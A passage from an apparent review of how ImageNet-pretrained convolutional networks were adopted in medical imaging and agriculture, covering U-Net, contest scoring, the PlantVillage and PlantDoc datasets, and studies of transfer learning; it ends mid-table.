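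None of this fully explains why the jump came in 2016, since labels were expensive and scans were three-dimensional both before and after. Free software and trained networks, however, began to spread in 2014, and a 2015 contest on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, released around 100,000 photographs of the retina. Part of the delay was also due to publishing time, since the work appeared at workshops and conferences before it reached journals. Nobody has measured how much each factor contributed.

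### Photographs of eyes and skin

Two studies became landmarks because they compared fine-tuned networks with medical specialists. Gulshan and colleagues (2016) studied diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness, and Esteva and colleagues (2017) studied skin cancer. Both tasks use flat colour photographs, so an ImageNet network needed little adaptation.

Both groups fine-tuned a pretrained Inception v3, a later version of the Google network that won ILSVRC 2014. In their survey, Litjens and colleagues reported that both networks performed at or near the level of human experts. They found no comparable result from a pretrained network used without fine-tuning.

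For the skin study, Esteva and colleagues trained a network on about 129,000 images, roughly a hundred times as many as earlier studies had used. Many earlier groups had used only pictures from specialised skin cameras, and researchers had long thought that computers could not diagnose skin cancer from ordinary photographs. Esteva's group used both kinds of image, and their network did as well as a panel of board-certified dermatologists.

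These results do not show how much ImageNet contributed. The skin study differed from earlier work in its network, its starting weights and, above all, its amount of data, so the improvement could have come from any of these. Litjens and colleagues could not tell whether Inception v3 was a better design for the task or just the default in popular software. Later researchers directly tested whether ImageNet weights help with medical images.

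Comparing networks with specialists on photographs alone tests only part of a doctor's work, because doctors also consider a patient's age, history and other information. Researchers who added this information to networks saw less improvement than they expected. One difficulty is that a few facts about the patient can have little influence beside the thousands of numbers describing the image.

### U-Net

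Many medical tasks, such as measuring a tumour or planning radiotherapy, need an outline. Segmentation provides one by labelling every pixel of an image. IDSIA did this in 2012 by running its network separately on the square around each pixel, which repeated most of the work because neighbouring squares overlap. The size of the square was also a compromise, because a larger one shows more of the surroundings but needs more pooling, which blurs the exact position of an edge.

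Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015), in *U-Net*, addressed both problems with a network that labels a large area in one pass. They extended an existing design, the fully convolutional network, which has no fully connected layers. U-Net has a contracting path that works out what is in the image and an expanding path that restores the detail:

1. At each level of the contracting path, the network applies two rounds of 3 × 3 filters, each followed by a ReLU. Pooling then halves the width and height of the maps, and the next level has twice as many maps.
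2. After four rounds of pooling, each position stands for a block of 16 × 16 pixels. The network has seen a wide area but has lost the exact position of thin structures.
3. At each level of the expanding path, the network doubles the width and height of the maps and halves their number, using filters that it learns in training.
4. It then places the maps from the same level of the contracting path next to the enlarged ones, and applies two more rounds of 3 × 3 filters. These copied maps, called skip connections, bring back the fine detail that pooling removed.
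5. A final layer, followed by softmax, turns the 64 numbers at each position into a probability for each category.

The 3 × 3 filters do not run past the edge of a map, so each round trims one pixel from every side. For an input 572 pixels wide, the table gives the map's width after the two rounds of filters at each level of the network.

| Level | Number of maps | Width, contracting path | Width, expanding path |
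|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 568 | 388 |
| 2 | 128 | 280 | 196 |
| 3 | 256 | 136 | 100 |
| 4 | 512 | 64 | 52 |
| Bottom | 1,024 | 28 | – |

The output is 92 pixels narrower than the input on each side, so the network labels only pixels whose full surroundings are in the input. To segment a large image, the program processes it in overlapping tiles and mirrors the image at its borders to supply the missing surroundings. The graphics card's memory therefore doesn't limit the size of the image.

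Cells often touch, and a program that misses the thin gap between two of them will count them as one. Ronneberger and colleagues made errors in these gaps more expensive. If p(x) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label of pixel x, training minimises

loss = −Σₓ w(x) · log p(x)

w(x) = w꜀(x) + 10 · exp(−(d₁ + d₂)² / (2 · 5²))

Here w꜀ balances common and rare categories, and d₁ and d₂ are the distances in pixels from x to the two nearest cells. A background pixel two pixels from each cell gets an extra weight of 7.3, while one ten pixels from each gets almost none.

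Because the group had few labelled images, they randomly stretched and bent the ones they used for training. They moved the points of a coarse 3 × 3 grid by about 10 pixels and smoothly shifted the pixels in between. Tissue varies in much the same way, so the results still looked like plausible cells, whereas a rigid object such as a bicycle would look less realistic after the same changes.

The contest IDSIA had entered was still accepting entries, and U-Net lowered the error in grouping pixels from 0.050 to 0.038 with the same 30 training images. It segmented a 512 × 512 image in less than a second, while IDSIA had needed 20 to 60 seconds per image on four older graphics cards. U-Net's margins were larger in a 2015 contest on living cells. The scores below measure the overlap between predicted and true cells, using the same ratio as ILSVRC's localisation task.

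| Cells | Training images | Second-best entry | U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour cells | 35, partly labelled | 83% | 92% |
| HeLa cells (a laboratory cell line) | 20 | 46% | 77.5% |

The thirty images amount to more than thirty labelled examples, because together they contain almost eight million labelled pixels. They are worth far less than eight million separate examples, though, because neighbouring pixels are very similar. The paper does not report results without the deformations, the skip connections or the special weights, so it is unclear which of them mattered most.

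Ronneberger and colleagues trained U-Net from random weights, so it owed little to the ImageNet photographs. It drew more on the research that followed AlexNet, including ReLUs, Caffe and the fully convolutional network. The group released its code and the trained networks, which others soon adapted. One team extended U-Net to three-dimensional images and trained it with labels on only a few slices of each. Another built V-Net, a three-dimensional version for prostate scans.

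V-Net also dealt with a problem that is especially serious for small lesions. If a lesion fills 100 of the million points in a scan, a program that marks nothing is right 99.99% of the time. V-Net's training therefore maximises the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × (points in both outlines) / (points in the predicted outline + points in the true outline)

A program that marks nothing scores 0, and one that marks 100 points, half of them correctly, scores 0.5. Other groups showed the network difficult examples more often or combined a close-up of each spot with a coarser view of its surroundings. Some of these designs later spread from medicine to other fields. *Image Segmentation Using Deep Learning* (2020) describes uses of U-Net such as finding roads in images.

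### Medical contests and their scoring

Medical researchers ran public contests before AlexNet. *Translational AI and Deep Learning in Diagnostic Pathology* describes one from 2010 on counting cells in slides of breast cancer and lymphoma. Twenty-three groups registered and five sent in results. The organisers of the 2012 brain-wiring contest cite Netflix's public competition to improve its film recommendations as a precedent, but their contest worked much like ILSVRC. Similar contests soon covered brain tumours, strokes, lung nodules and skin lesions.

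In CAMELYON16, a 2016 contest, programs searched microscope slides of lymph nodes for breast cancer that had spread. According to Litjens and colleagues, the top entry performed as well as a human expert. The team kept the same network but added a step that adjusted the slides' colours, which vary with the dyes that laboratories use. This raised the program's AUC, a measure of how well it separated slides with cancer from slides without, from 0.92 to 0.99. In the Kaggle retina contest, too, teams with identical network designs got widely different results. Litjens and colleagues concluded that the exact design matters less than knowledge of the task and careful preparation of the images.

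Medical test sets are often tiny by ImageNet's standards. The 2012 test images contained 101 dividing cells, so finding one more raises the share found by about one percentage point. Choosing a score is also harder. In the brain-wiring contest, a one-pixel gap in a boundary can join two neurons and ruin the map, while a slightly thick boundary does no harm. Counting wrong pixels would penalise the thick boundary far more.

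The organisers therefore ranked entries by a Rand score, which asks whether pairs of pixels belong to the same cell. Let pᵢⱼ be the share of pixels that lie in cell *i* of the prediction and cell *j* of the true map, and let sᵢ and tⱼ be the shares in each predicted and each true cell. Then

score = Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ² / (½ Σᵢ sᵢ² + ½ Σⱼ tⱼ²)

A perfect map scores 1. If an image contains two cells of equal size and the program joins them, the score is 0.5 / (½ · 1 + ½ · 0.5), or 0.67, even if only one pixel is wrong.

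After the contest, Arganda-Carreras and colleagues rescored all 13 entries with a measure from information theory, based on how much information one map gives about the other. The winner stayed the same, but the ranking of the other entries changed considerably.

| Team | Rank by Rand score | Rank by information score |
|---|---|---|
| IDSIA | 1 | 1 |
| BlackEagles | 2 | 7 |
| MLL-ETH | 3 | 6 |
| SCI | 4 | 2 |
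| Harvard | 6 | 3 |
| UCL | 8 | 4 |

Even the comparison with people depended on which score was used. One human expert did better than IDSIA's network on the Rand score (0.971 against the network's 0.944) but worse on the information score (0.941 against 0.968). The organisers also found that their original scoring was too sensitive to boundary thickness, and proposed a version that ignores the boundary pixels.

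U-Net's first place in the same contest in 2015 also depended on how entries were scored. It had the lowest warping error, which counts wrongly split and joined cells, but two other entries had a lower Rand error. The better of the two had a Rand error of 0.019, against U-Net's 0.038, but ranked tenth on warping error. Ronneberger and colleagues, who were competing with these methods, report that the team behind one of them had submitted 78 different solutions. With that many attempts, a team can tune its program to the test images even when the labels are hidden.

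Maier-Hein and colleagues (2018) found the same weakness in biomedical image contests more generally, where rankings could change depending on how entries were scored. A reporting guideline for such contests, BIAS (Biomedical Image Analysis ChallengeS), followed. *DeepISLES* used it to describe the design of a 2022 contest on outlining strokes in brain scans. Such a guideline cannot make a ranking stable, but it helps readers see which choices the organisers made and ask whether different choices would have produced a different winner.

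## How deep learning entered agriculture

Medical researchers had trained convolutional networks on image patches since 1995, but agricultural researchers mostly relied on hand-written rules and measurements until about 2015. They then began to adopt networks from ImageNet to identify leaf diseases, find fruit, tell weeds from crops and measure plants.

### Thresholds, textures and small classifiers

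*Digital image processing techniques for detecting, quantifying and classifying plant diseases* (Barbedo, 2013) reviewed about three decades of programs for detecting plant disease in photographs. The simplest used thresholds. Diseased tissue is often yellow or brown, so one program for maize began by marking every pixel with more red than green. Its developers reported that 98% of these pixels belonged to a diseased area. Another program detected damage by the fall armyworm, a caterpillar that eats maize. It converted the photograph to greyscale, applied a brightness threshold and divided the image into 12 blocks. It then counted the separate damaged spots in each block that contained enough leaf, and classified the plant as damaged if a count was above ten.

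Other programs measured texture, often with a co-occurrence matrix, a table of how often each pair of brightness values occurs side by side. A speckled leaf has more unequal pairs than a smooth one. Researchers reduced the table to a few numbers, added measures of colour and shape, and passed everything to an SVM or a small neural network. One group used 39 texture measures to identify three citrus diseases. These neural networks usually received measurements that researchers had chosen, whereas the early medical networks had worked directly on pixels.

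Barbedo called the progress "a little timid". Many methods worked for only one species, sometimes only at one growth stage, and most researchers had photographed leaves under controlled laboratory conditions. One group that tried to automate the threshold for citrus canker, a bacterial disease, found that no fixed value worked under all lighting conditions.

Programs for finding fruit had similar trouble outdoors. One found apples by their colour and the way they reflect light, then kept only the regions that were mostly round. Plant breeders could read a plant's genes much faster than anyone could measure the plant, a problem that *Deep Plant Phenomics* calls the phenotyping bottleneck. According to *Crop Phenomics*, automatic measurement worked acceptably for simple traits such as biomass under tightly controlled conditions, but worked poorly for other species and surroundings.

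### The PlantVillage photographs

Researchers who wanted to train a deep network on crop diseases had no large public dataset until November 2015. That month David Hughes of Penn State and Marcel Salathé of EPFL, a Swiss university, released more than 50,000 photographs through PlantVillage, their website on crop health. *An open access repository of images on plant health* (Hughes and Salathé, 2015) describes how they made the collection.

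Two technicians took most of the photographs at research stations linked to American universities. They picked leaves from trial plots where the crop had one disease, laid each leaf on grey or black paper, and photographed it with an ordinary digital camera. They usually took four to seven pictures of each leaf, turning it between shots. Maize and squash leaves were too large for one close-up, so the technicians photographed them in sections. The team later cropped away much of the background and rotated the images so that every leaf tip pointed up. Plant pathologists made the diagnoses, and in many cases they had infected the plants themselves.

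The technicians took these photographs outdoors, in sun and under cloud, to capture some of the variety in lighting found in farmers' phone photos, though later papers often call them laboratory images. They still showed single leaves on plain paper, which look very different from plants in a field.

The dataset covers 14 crops and 26 diseases, with 38 classes that each pair a crop with a disease or with healthy leaves. A third of the images show tomato leaves. All 5,507 orange leaves have citrus greening, all 5,090 soybean leaves are healthy, and squash, blueberry and raspberry also have only one class each. These five crops account for 14,305 images, or 26% of the total, and a program can classify them correctly by recognising the plant, without detecting disease.

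Hughes and Salathé cited ILSVRC as an example of how a public contest can produce better algorithms, and they planned to publish the label file only after holding their own contest. In Penn State's *Smartphones enlisted in the battle versus crop disease* (2015), Salathé called online competitions the next step. The eventual aim was a phone app that would diagnose crop disease from a snapshot.

### 99% on PlantVillage and 31% elsewhere

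The best-known study of the photographs, *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection* (Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé, 2016), came from the same team. They trained two networks from ILSVRC, AlexNet and the 2014 winner GoogLeNet, starting each from both random weights and ImageNet weights. They also used three versions of the images (colour, greyscale, and leaves cut out from the background) and five ways of dividing them between training and testing. This gave 60 experiments, which they ran in a modified copy of Caffe.

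The researchers fine-tuned every layer of the pretrained networks. They kept all pictures of the same leaf in either the training set or the test set, because a network trained on one picture of a leaf could classify another by recognising the leaf rather than the disease. But they knew which pictures showed the same leaf for only 41,112 of the 54,306 images, so some of the remaining leaves may have appeared in both sets.

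The table gives the share of colour test images for which the network named both crop and condition correctly.

| Network and starting weights | Trained on 80% of images | Trained on 20% of images |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, random | 97.82% | 91.30% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 99.28% | 97.38% |
| GoogLeNet, random | 98.37% | 94.29% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 99.35% | 98.21% |

Pretraining cut AlexNet's errors by about two thirds with either amount of training data. The weakest of the 60 experiments, in which AlexNet trained from random weights on a fifth of the greyscale images, still reached 85.5%.

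Mohanty and colleagues worried that the networks might be relying on differences in how the team had taken the pictures. Some parts of the dataset had strong colour casts, which the networks could have used to predict the label. The program that cut out the leaves also corrected these casts, and GoogLeNet still reached 99.24%. The network could therefore classify the leaves without the background or the casts, although a later experiment confirmed that it could use a background when one was present. However, the cut-out leaves still came from the same plots and cameras.

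The team then tested the networks on 121 images found through the search engine Bing and 119 from IPM Images, an online collection, after checking by eye that the pictures were suitable. Accuracy was 31.4% on the Bing images and 31.7% on the IPM images, compared with 2.6% for random guessing among 38 classes. The correct class was among the network's top five predictions for 53% of the Bing images and 66% of the IPM images.

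With only 121 images, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus eight points, much smaller than the 68-point fall. The figures may also overstate the method's accuracy, because they come from whichever trained network did best on each set, and a network chosen in advance could have done worse.

Farmers normally know what they are growing, so the team also tested the network with the crop identified in advance. On the Bing images, accuracy rose to 47.8% for crops with at least two classes. Guessing is also more accurate in this version, at 22.5%.

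Mohanty and colleagues reported accuracies of both 99.35% and 31.4% in the abstract of their April 2016 preprint. The abstract of the journal version, published that September, gives only the higher figure, and the lower one appears in the body of the paper. The higher figure became better known. Albert, Bille and Leonard (2025), in *Leveraging deep learning for plant disease identification*, still cite 99.35% in their introduction as evidence of what convolutional networks can do, without mentioning the drop to 31.4%.

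### What the study took from ImageNet

The study used networks, starting weights and software from ImageNet research. Its task also followed the ImageNet format, with a fixed list of categories, one label per picture, one object filling most of the frame, and a score on test images from the same collection as the training images.

Randomly dividing one collection of photographs into training and test sets had different consequences for leaves than for ImageNet. ImageNet's training and test photographs also shared a source, the web, but many people had taken them with different cameras in different places, so a network had to cope with that variety to do well. When two technicians take most of the leaf pictures, both sets contain pictures made the same way, and a high score mainly shows that the network can handle more of them.

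Unlike many later groups, Mohanty and colleagues tested on images from outside their dataset and published the result. They concluded that more, and more varied, training images would be enough to raise the accuracy substantially. This was a reasonable hope, but they had not tested it, because their experiments changed the number of training images but not their variety.

### Fruit detection and root measurement

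The borrowed methods suited some other tasks better. In *DeepFruits*, Sa, Ge and colleagues (2016) wanted a robot to find sweet peppers that were often shaded or half hidden among leaves. This is object detection on colour photographs, and ILSVRC has categories for bell peppers, strawberries and oranges. The group used Faster R-CNN, a successor to R-CNN in which one network proposes regions and classifies them. They started from ImageNet weights and fine-tuned the network on their own pictures. *High-throughput field crop phenotyping* describes the system as among the first to show what convolutional networks could do for fruit detection.

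They scored it by F1, the F-score used in the contest on dividing cells. With precision P (the share of detections that are fruit) and recall R (the share of fruit detected), the formula is

F1 = 2 · P · R / (P + R)

In one picture with five fruits, the detector found four and also marked three things that were not fruit. Precision was 4/7, recall 4/5 and F1 0.67. Raising the required confidence from 0.80 to 0.85 removed all three false detections and kept the four correct ones, so F1 rose to 0.89.

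The group's earlier system combined hand-designed texture and colour features with features learned from unlabelled data, and it achieved an F1 score of 0.807 on sweet peppers. The new system scored 0.838 using colour and near-infrared images together. The score rose only modestly, but processing and labelling became much faster. The old system took more than five minutes to process an image, mostly to calculate features, and the new one took 0.4 seconds. Labelling five training images pixel by pixel took about 470 seconds, while drawing boxes took 43. The new system reached an F1 of about 0.7 with ten training images, and adding a new kind of fruit took about four hours of labelling and training.

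The group's detector had an F1 score above 0.8 for all seven fruits, but the test sets were small (11 images for avocados), and pictures of five of the fruits came from Google searches. The group showed examples of successful detections for a different farm and camera but gave no score.

In plant measurement, controlled photographs are an advantage. In *Deep machine learning provides state-of-the-art performance in image-based plant phenotyping*, Pound, Atkinson and colleagues (2017) trained one network to recognise the root tips of wheat seedlings and another to recognise the tips and bases of leaves and ears. The networks correctly classified 98.4% of root patches and 97.3% of shoot patches, compared with the 80% to 90% typical of earlier systems.

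To find the root tips in a whole image, the group moved the network across it in steps of four pixels. They used the tips' positions to calculate traits of the root system, then looked for quantitative trait loci, which are regions of DNA where differences between plants are associated with differences in a trait. Earlier researchers had found 14 such regions for these traits with a partly manual method, and the automatic method found 12 of them.

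The pictures used in the genetic analysis were also in the network's training data, which weakens this comparison. It is still closer to real use than accuracy on PlantVillage. A laboratory grows its seedlings in the same pouches and photographs them on the same stand every time, so future pictures should resemble the training set. Because the analysis covers 1,709 pictures of 92 wheat lines, a few missed tips matter less to it than one wrong diagnosis does to a farmer.

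### Timing compared with medicine

For *Deep Learning in Agriculture* (2018), Kamilaris and Prenafeta-Boldú searched for papers that mentioned deep learning together with agriculture or farming and found 40 that reported usable results.

| Year | Papers |
|---|---|
| Before 2015 | 3 |
| 2015 | 7 |
| 2016 | 15 |
| 2017 | 15 |

Two of the three early papers predicted the growth of pigs and chickens from sensor readings, not images. Seventeen of the 40 papers that Kamilaris and Prenafeta-Boldú surveyed used well-known networks such as AlexNet and VGG, and most of these started from pretrained weights. Caffe was the most popular software among them, and they suggest this was because it came with ready-made networks.

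Deep learning became common in medicine and agriculture at almost the same time, although medicine had started much earlier. Three quarters of the agricultural papers appeared in 2016 or 2017, and most of the medical papers that Litjens and colleagues reviewed also dated from 2016 or later. This timing is consistent with researchers in both fields waiting for the same software and trained weights, though the agricultural sample is small.

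When researchers compared methods on the same data, deep learning nearly always performed better, typically exceeding SVMs by one to eight points of accuracy. The one exception was a plant-recognition task on which an older method using local descriptors did better than a convolutional network.

Plant disease researchers were still using AlexNet in 2018, long after vision researchers had moved on to better networks. *Plant Diseases recognition on images using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) lists studies from that year that applied it to 600 images of rice and 1,184 of cucumbers. Later counts of papers are less useful for dating deep learning's entry into agriculture. Albert and colleagues found 253 documents on plant disease in the Scopus database, but they searched only from 2018 and only for documents that also matched terms for generative models, which create artificial images.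 The true number of papers on deep learning for plant disease is probably much higher.

### Photographs from outdoors

The obvious way to address the drop in accuracy on outside images was to collect pictures with natural backgrounds. For *PlantDoc*, Singh, Jain and colleagues (2019) downloaded about 20,900 pictures from the web by searching for the names of PlantVillage's 38 classes. They removed unsuitable ones, had two people check each of the rest, and dropped classes with fewer than 50 images. The work took about 300 hours and left 2,598 photographs in 27 classes. They also drew boxes around the leaves and cropped out 9,216 of them to make a separate dataset.

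The table gives accuracy on these cut-out leaves. All the networks began with ImageNet weights.

| Further training | VGG16 | Inception v3 | Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlantVillage only | 19.7% | 30.8% | 39.9% |
| PlantDoc only | 44.5% | 46.7% | 49.0% |
| PlantVillage, then PlantDoc | 60.4% | 62.1% | 70.5% |

Networks trained only on PlantVillage did poorly on outdoor pictures, but training on PlantVillage before training on outdoor pictures added 15 to 21 points. The comparison between the two datasets slightly favours PlantDoc, because the group tested the PlantDoc-trained networks on a fifth of the leaves and the PlantVillage-trained ones on all of them, and did not report whether it kept leaves from the same photograph in the same training or test set. On whole photographs, the best result was only 29.7%. The group shrank every image to 100 × 100 pixels, which may have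 erased small spots.

Singh and colleagues, who were not plant pathologists, warned that some labels in PlantDoc may be wrong, since bacterial spot and Septoria leaf spot on tomatoes look much alike. People also tend to publish clear examples of a disease, so web pictures are not a fair sample of what farmers see. "PlantDoc" no longer means one fixed set of images, so scores from different papers are not always comparable. *A Data-Centric Review of Plant Disease Datasets* (2026) counts 2,569 images, while *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2026) lists 2,922.

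Other groups collected photographs from fields. Researchers in Uganda gathered pictures of cassava, many of them taken by farmers, and released them through contests on Kaggle. Wiesner-Hanks, Stewart and colleagues (2018) marked disease symptoms in field photographs of maize for *Image set for deep learning*. In such photographs, a simple program easily confuses the disease with other dead tissue.

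Of these datasets, Global Wheat Head Detection is organised most like ImageNet. Breeders want to know how many heads, the tops that carry the grain, a plot has. David, Madec and colleagues (2020), in *Global Wheat Head Detection (GWHD) dataset*, explain that heads are hard to count because they differ with variety, growth stage and viewing angle. The first version had 4,700 images with 193,634 labelled heads from seven countries or institutions, and was accompanied by a Kaggle contest. According to *Global Wheat Head Dataset 2021* (2021), the contest showed that the data needed more variety and better labels. The team rechecked the old labels, added 1,722 images from five more countries and opened a new contest.

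Training on outdoor pictures does not solve the problem by itself. In *Impact of dataset on the study of crop disease image recognition*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained networks on either PlantVillage or IDADP, a Chinese collection of more than 50,000 pictures from fields and greenhouses. They tested both sets of networks on five classes that the collections share. The table gives accuracy for ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer network. The last row combines the classes, weighted by their number of test images.

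| Class | PlantVillage to PlantVillage | PlantVillage to field | Field to field | Field to PlantVillage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize common rust | 100% | 4% | 50% | 1% |
| Maize northern leaf blight | 98% | 87% | 87% | 4% |
| Healthy maize | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Tomato early blight | 99% | 60% | 100% | 8% |
| Healthy grape | 100% | 47% | 100% | 17% |
| All | 99% | 62% | 90% | 27% |

The network trained on field pictures did even worse on PlantVillage than the PlantVillage network did on field pictures. It had more classes to confuse, 52 instead of 38, but it clearly had not learned to recognize rust or blight in a way that also worked on a leaf lying on paper. The 90% accuracy on field pictures, like the 99% on PlantVillage, was measured by randomly splitting a single collection into training and test pictures, so it may also overstate accuracy on a farm that supplied no pictures.

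Studies from 2026 test more deliberately how well a model trained on one dataset works on another. For example, *Description-Guided CLIP Adaptation with Local Evidence Calibration for Few-Shot Plant Disease Recognition* (2026) tests this between PlantVillage and PlantDoc, using 1,968 PlantDoc pictures from the 21 classes the two datasets share. The researchers scored tomatoes separately from other crops. They also searched for near-duplicates between the datasets, which would have made the test too easy, and found none.

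*Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts* tests on both PlantDoc and pictures taken for robots in real fields. Its PlantDoc test set has 252 images for 27 classes, about nine per class. At an accuracy of 70%, the margin of error would be almost six points, too wide to distinguish most competing methods. The field data came through a research collaboration and is not public, so other groups cannot repeat that part of the test as they could with ILSVRC.

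### Mixed diseases, early symptoms, growth stages and new farms

A plant can have two diseases at once, but PlantVillage's leaves came from plots with a single disease, and each picture has one label. Softmax probabilities add up to 100%, so a network cannot give both early blight and leaf mould a probability of 90%. A separate yes-or-no output for each disease would allow that, but researchers would need pictures with every disease labelled. PlantDoc's bounding boxes help when neighbouring leaves have different diseases, but not when one leaf has two.

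Detecting disease early is harder. Barbedo noted that some diseases show no visible signs until it is too late to act, and that others appear only in light outside the visible range. Mohanty and colleagues warned that early diagnosis by eye is often difficult and that laboratory tests are more reliable. Many diseases begin on the underside of the leaf or on another part of the plant, so a photograph of the upper side misses their first signs.

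Crops also change as they grow. In one study that Kamilaris and Prenafeta-Boldú describe, a network trained only on young plants to distinguish crops from weeds was 37.6% less accurate on plants photographed four weeks later. The young plants lacked some of the features of the older ones. In another study, two more weeks of growth lowered recall by 9% but raised precision by 2%. Sa and colleagues found that their detector could handle fruit down to about half the size of those in its training pictures but missed smaller ones.

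Only eight of the 40 studies in the survey tested on a different dataset from the one used for training, and just three of those used different fields. Some of the eight still reported accuracies of 94% to 97%, so a network can sometimes remain accurate in a new place. Eight studies are too few to show which changes lower accuracy. To find out, researchers would have to leave whole farms and seasons out of the training data and report the accuracy for each separately.

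## What success on ImageNet predicts about other images

Medical and agricultural researchers who adopted ImageNet networks usually assumed that ImageNet weights were a better starting point than random ones, that a network that did better on ImageNet would also do better on their own images, and that an ImageNet score measured how well a network would recognise objects in new photographs. Any one of these assumptions can hold while the others fail, so researchers have had to test them separately.

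### Starting from ImageNet weights

For ordinary photographs, ImageNet weights nearly always help, though sometimes very little. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained 16 network designs on 12 datasets, including photographs of food, birds, pets and cars. Starting from ImageNet weights gave higher accuracy than starting from random ones in 189 of the 192 combinations. The gain was tiny for cars and aircraft. Their best network for cars learned to recognize 196 car models from just 8,144 photographs, and classified 93.3% of new photographs correctly with ImageNet weights and 92.7% without. For aircraft, the figures were 89.0% and 88.8%.

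Medical images give more reason to doubt that success on ImageNet carries over. An ImageNet photograph usually has one main subject, while a diseased retina may differ from a healthy one only in a few small red dots. ImageNet networks also need many weights to tell 1,000 categories apart, while a medical task may have only five. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) tested the usual practice on two large collections. One had about 250,000 retinal photographs for training networks to identify patients whose diabetic retinopathy needed a specialist's attention. The other had about 223,000 chest X-rays labelled for five conditions.

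The group trained two standard ImageNet networks and four smaller networks of its own design on the retinal photographs. The smaller networks had only four or five convolutional layers. The table gives the average AUC over three runs.

| Network | Weights (millions) | AUC, random start | AUC, ImageNet start | Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 | 0.964 | 0.967 | 92.0% |
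| Inception v3 | 22.9 | 0.966 | 0.967 | 93.9% |
| CBR-LargeT | 8.5 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 77.5% |
| CBR-LargeW | 8.4 | 0.958 | 0.958 | 75.1% |
| CBR-Small | 2.1 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 67.6% |
| CBR-Tiny | 1.1 | 0.958 | 0.958 | 73.5% |

ImageNet weights let ResNet-50 rank three more pairs of patients in 1,000 correctly. The smaller networks gained almost nothing.

The X-ray results were more mixed. Averaged over the five conditions, ImageNet weights lowered ResNet-50's AUC from 0.835 to 0.832 and raised the four small networks' AUCs by 0.001 to 0.018. All five networks got better at detecting fluid in the lungs (edema), one by 0.049, but four got worse at detecting consolidation, in which part of the lung fills with material and turns solid. Raghu and colleagues concluded that pretraining did not significantly help. However, the experiment had only three runs per network, and results typically varied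 by about 0.01 between runs, so it could easily have missed a real gain of that size.

Few hospitals have 200,000 labelled images, so the group repeated the retina test with fewer. With 5,000 images, ResNet-50 reached an AUC of 0.922 when it started from random weights and 0.946 when it started from ImageNet weights. The gap between the two shrank to 0.015 with 10,000 images, 0.004 with 50,000 and 0.001 with 100,000.

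Raghu and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of pretraining on small datasets to network size. CBR-LargeT, about a third as large as ResNet-50, reached 0.936 when trained from random weights on 5,000 images, and starting from ImageNet weights raised that only to 0.939. Still, the pretrained ResNet-50 had the best result, so a laboratory with 5,000 images would have done well to follow the usual practice of starting with a pretrained network.

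### Faster training

ImageNet weights did clearly speed up training, but the group found that reusing features learned from photographs accounts for only part of the effect. They replaced the ImageNet weights in each layer with random numbers that had the same average and spread. This erased everything the filters had learned, yet the network still trained faster than from an ordinary random start. With 10,000 retinal images, it reached an AUC of 0.944, compared with 0.933 for ordinary random weights and 0.948 for the real ImageNet weights, so nearly three quarters of the gain in AUC came without any learned features.

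The features the network did reuse were mostly in its lowest layers, as Yosinski and colleagues' experiments on photographs would suggest. Copying only the first layer of ResNet-50 brought the largest single gain in speed. Training went just as well when the group replaced that layer's filters with Gabor filters, which are striped patterns that are calculated from a formula and respond to edges at a given angle. Edge filters are useful for retinal photographs, but getting them does not require training on a million labelled ImageNet pictures.

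### Larger networks and more photographs

Mustafa, Loh and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging*, suspected that *Transfusion* had tested pretraining on too small a scale. Their smallest network had 24 million weights, as large as the largest in that study, and their largest had 380 million. They pretrained the networks on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, the full ImageNet database of 14 million, or 300 million web photographs from Google's JFT collection.

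They compared these with an ordinary ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the improvement from the largest network with the largest pretraining set, first on test images from the same source as the training images and then on images from other clinics or countries. The last column gives the share of the medical training data that the large network needed to match the ordinary one.

| Task | Gain, same source | Gain, new source | Data needed to match |
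|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer in mammograms (AUC) | 0.012 | 0.015 | 62% |
| Five conditions in chest X-rays (AUC) | 0.012 | 0.019 | 41% |
| Skin conditions (accuracy) | 5.3 points | 6.3 points | 30% |

The gains were larger on images from new sources, which matters to a hospital that supplied none of the training data. The larger pretraining set accounted for part of these gains, contributing 0.006 on mammograms, 0.013 on X-rays and 0.9 of the 6.3 points on skin images. The rest came from the network's size and other changes in its design. Pretraining on ImageNet's 14 million photographs also worked nearly as well as pretraining on JFT's 300 million.

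These results contradict *Transfusion* less directly than they may seem to, because Raghu and colleagues compared ImageNet weights with random ones, while Mustafa and colleagues' baseline already had ImageNet weights. The Mustafa study is good evidence that a hospital can improve on the standard ImageNet weights, but it provides little evidence of how much those weights help compared with random ones.

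### Pretraining on medical images

Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about whether pretraining on medical images works better than pretraining on photographs, as it should if photographs are a poor match for medical images. Most of these studies use self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. In one common version, the program makes two altered copies of an image, feeds each to a separate copy of a network, and trains one network to match the other's output.

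In *General Methods Make Great Domain-specific Foundation Models* (2025), Ambsdorf, Munk and colleagues used this method to pretrain a network called UltraDINO on two million Danish ultrasound images of unborn babies. They compared it with networks pretrained on photographs and with USFM, which another group had pretrained on two million ultrasound images of many organs. All were vision transformers, a newer kind of network that cuts an image into patches and learns how the patches relate to each other.

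The tests used images from other countries. On the Chinese images, the networks outlined the baby's head and the mother's pubic joint after training on images from four patients. On the Brazilian images, they outlined organs in the baby's abdomen after training on either 20 or 942 images. On the Spanish images, they identified which standard view each image showed, with the pretrained layers frozen. The first three results columns show Dice scores and the last shows F1 scores, all in per cent.

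| Pretraining images | China, 4 patients | Brazil, 20 images | Brazil, 942 images | Spain, frozen layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million fetal ultrasound (UltraDINO) | 86.0 | 74.2 | 79.5 | 95.1 |
| 2 million ultrasound, many organs (USFM) | 83.1 | 66.5 | 78.9 | 42.8 |
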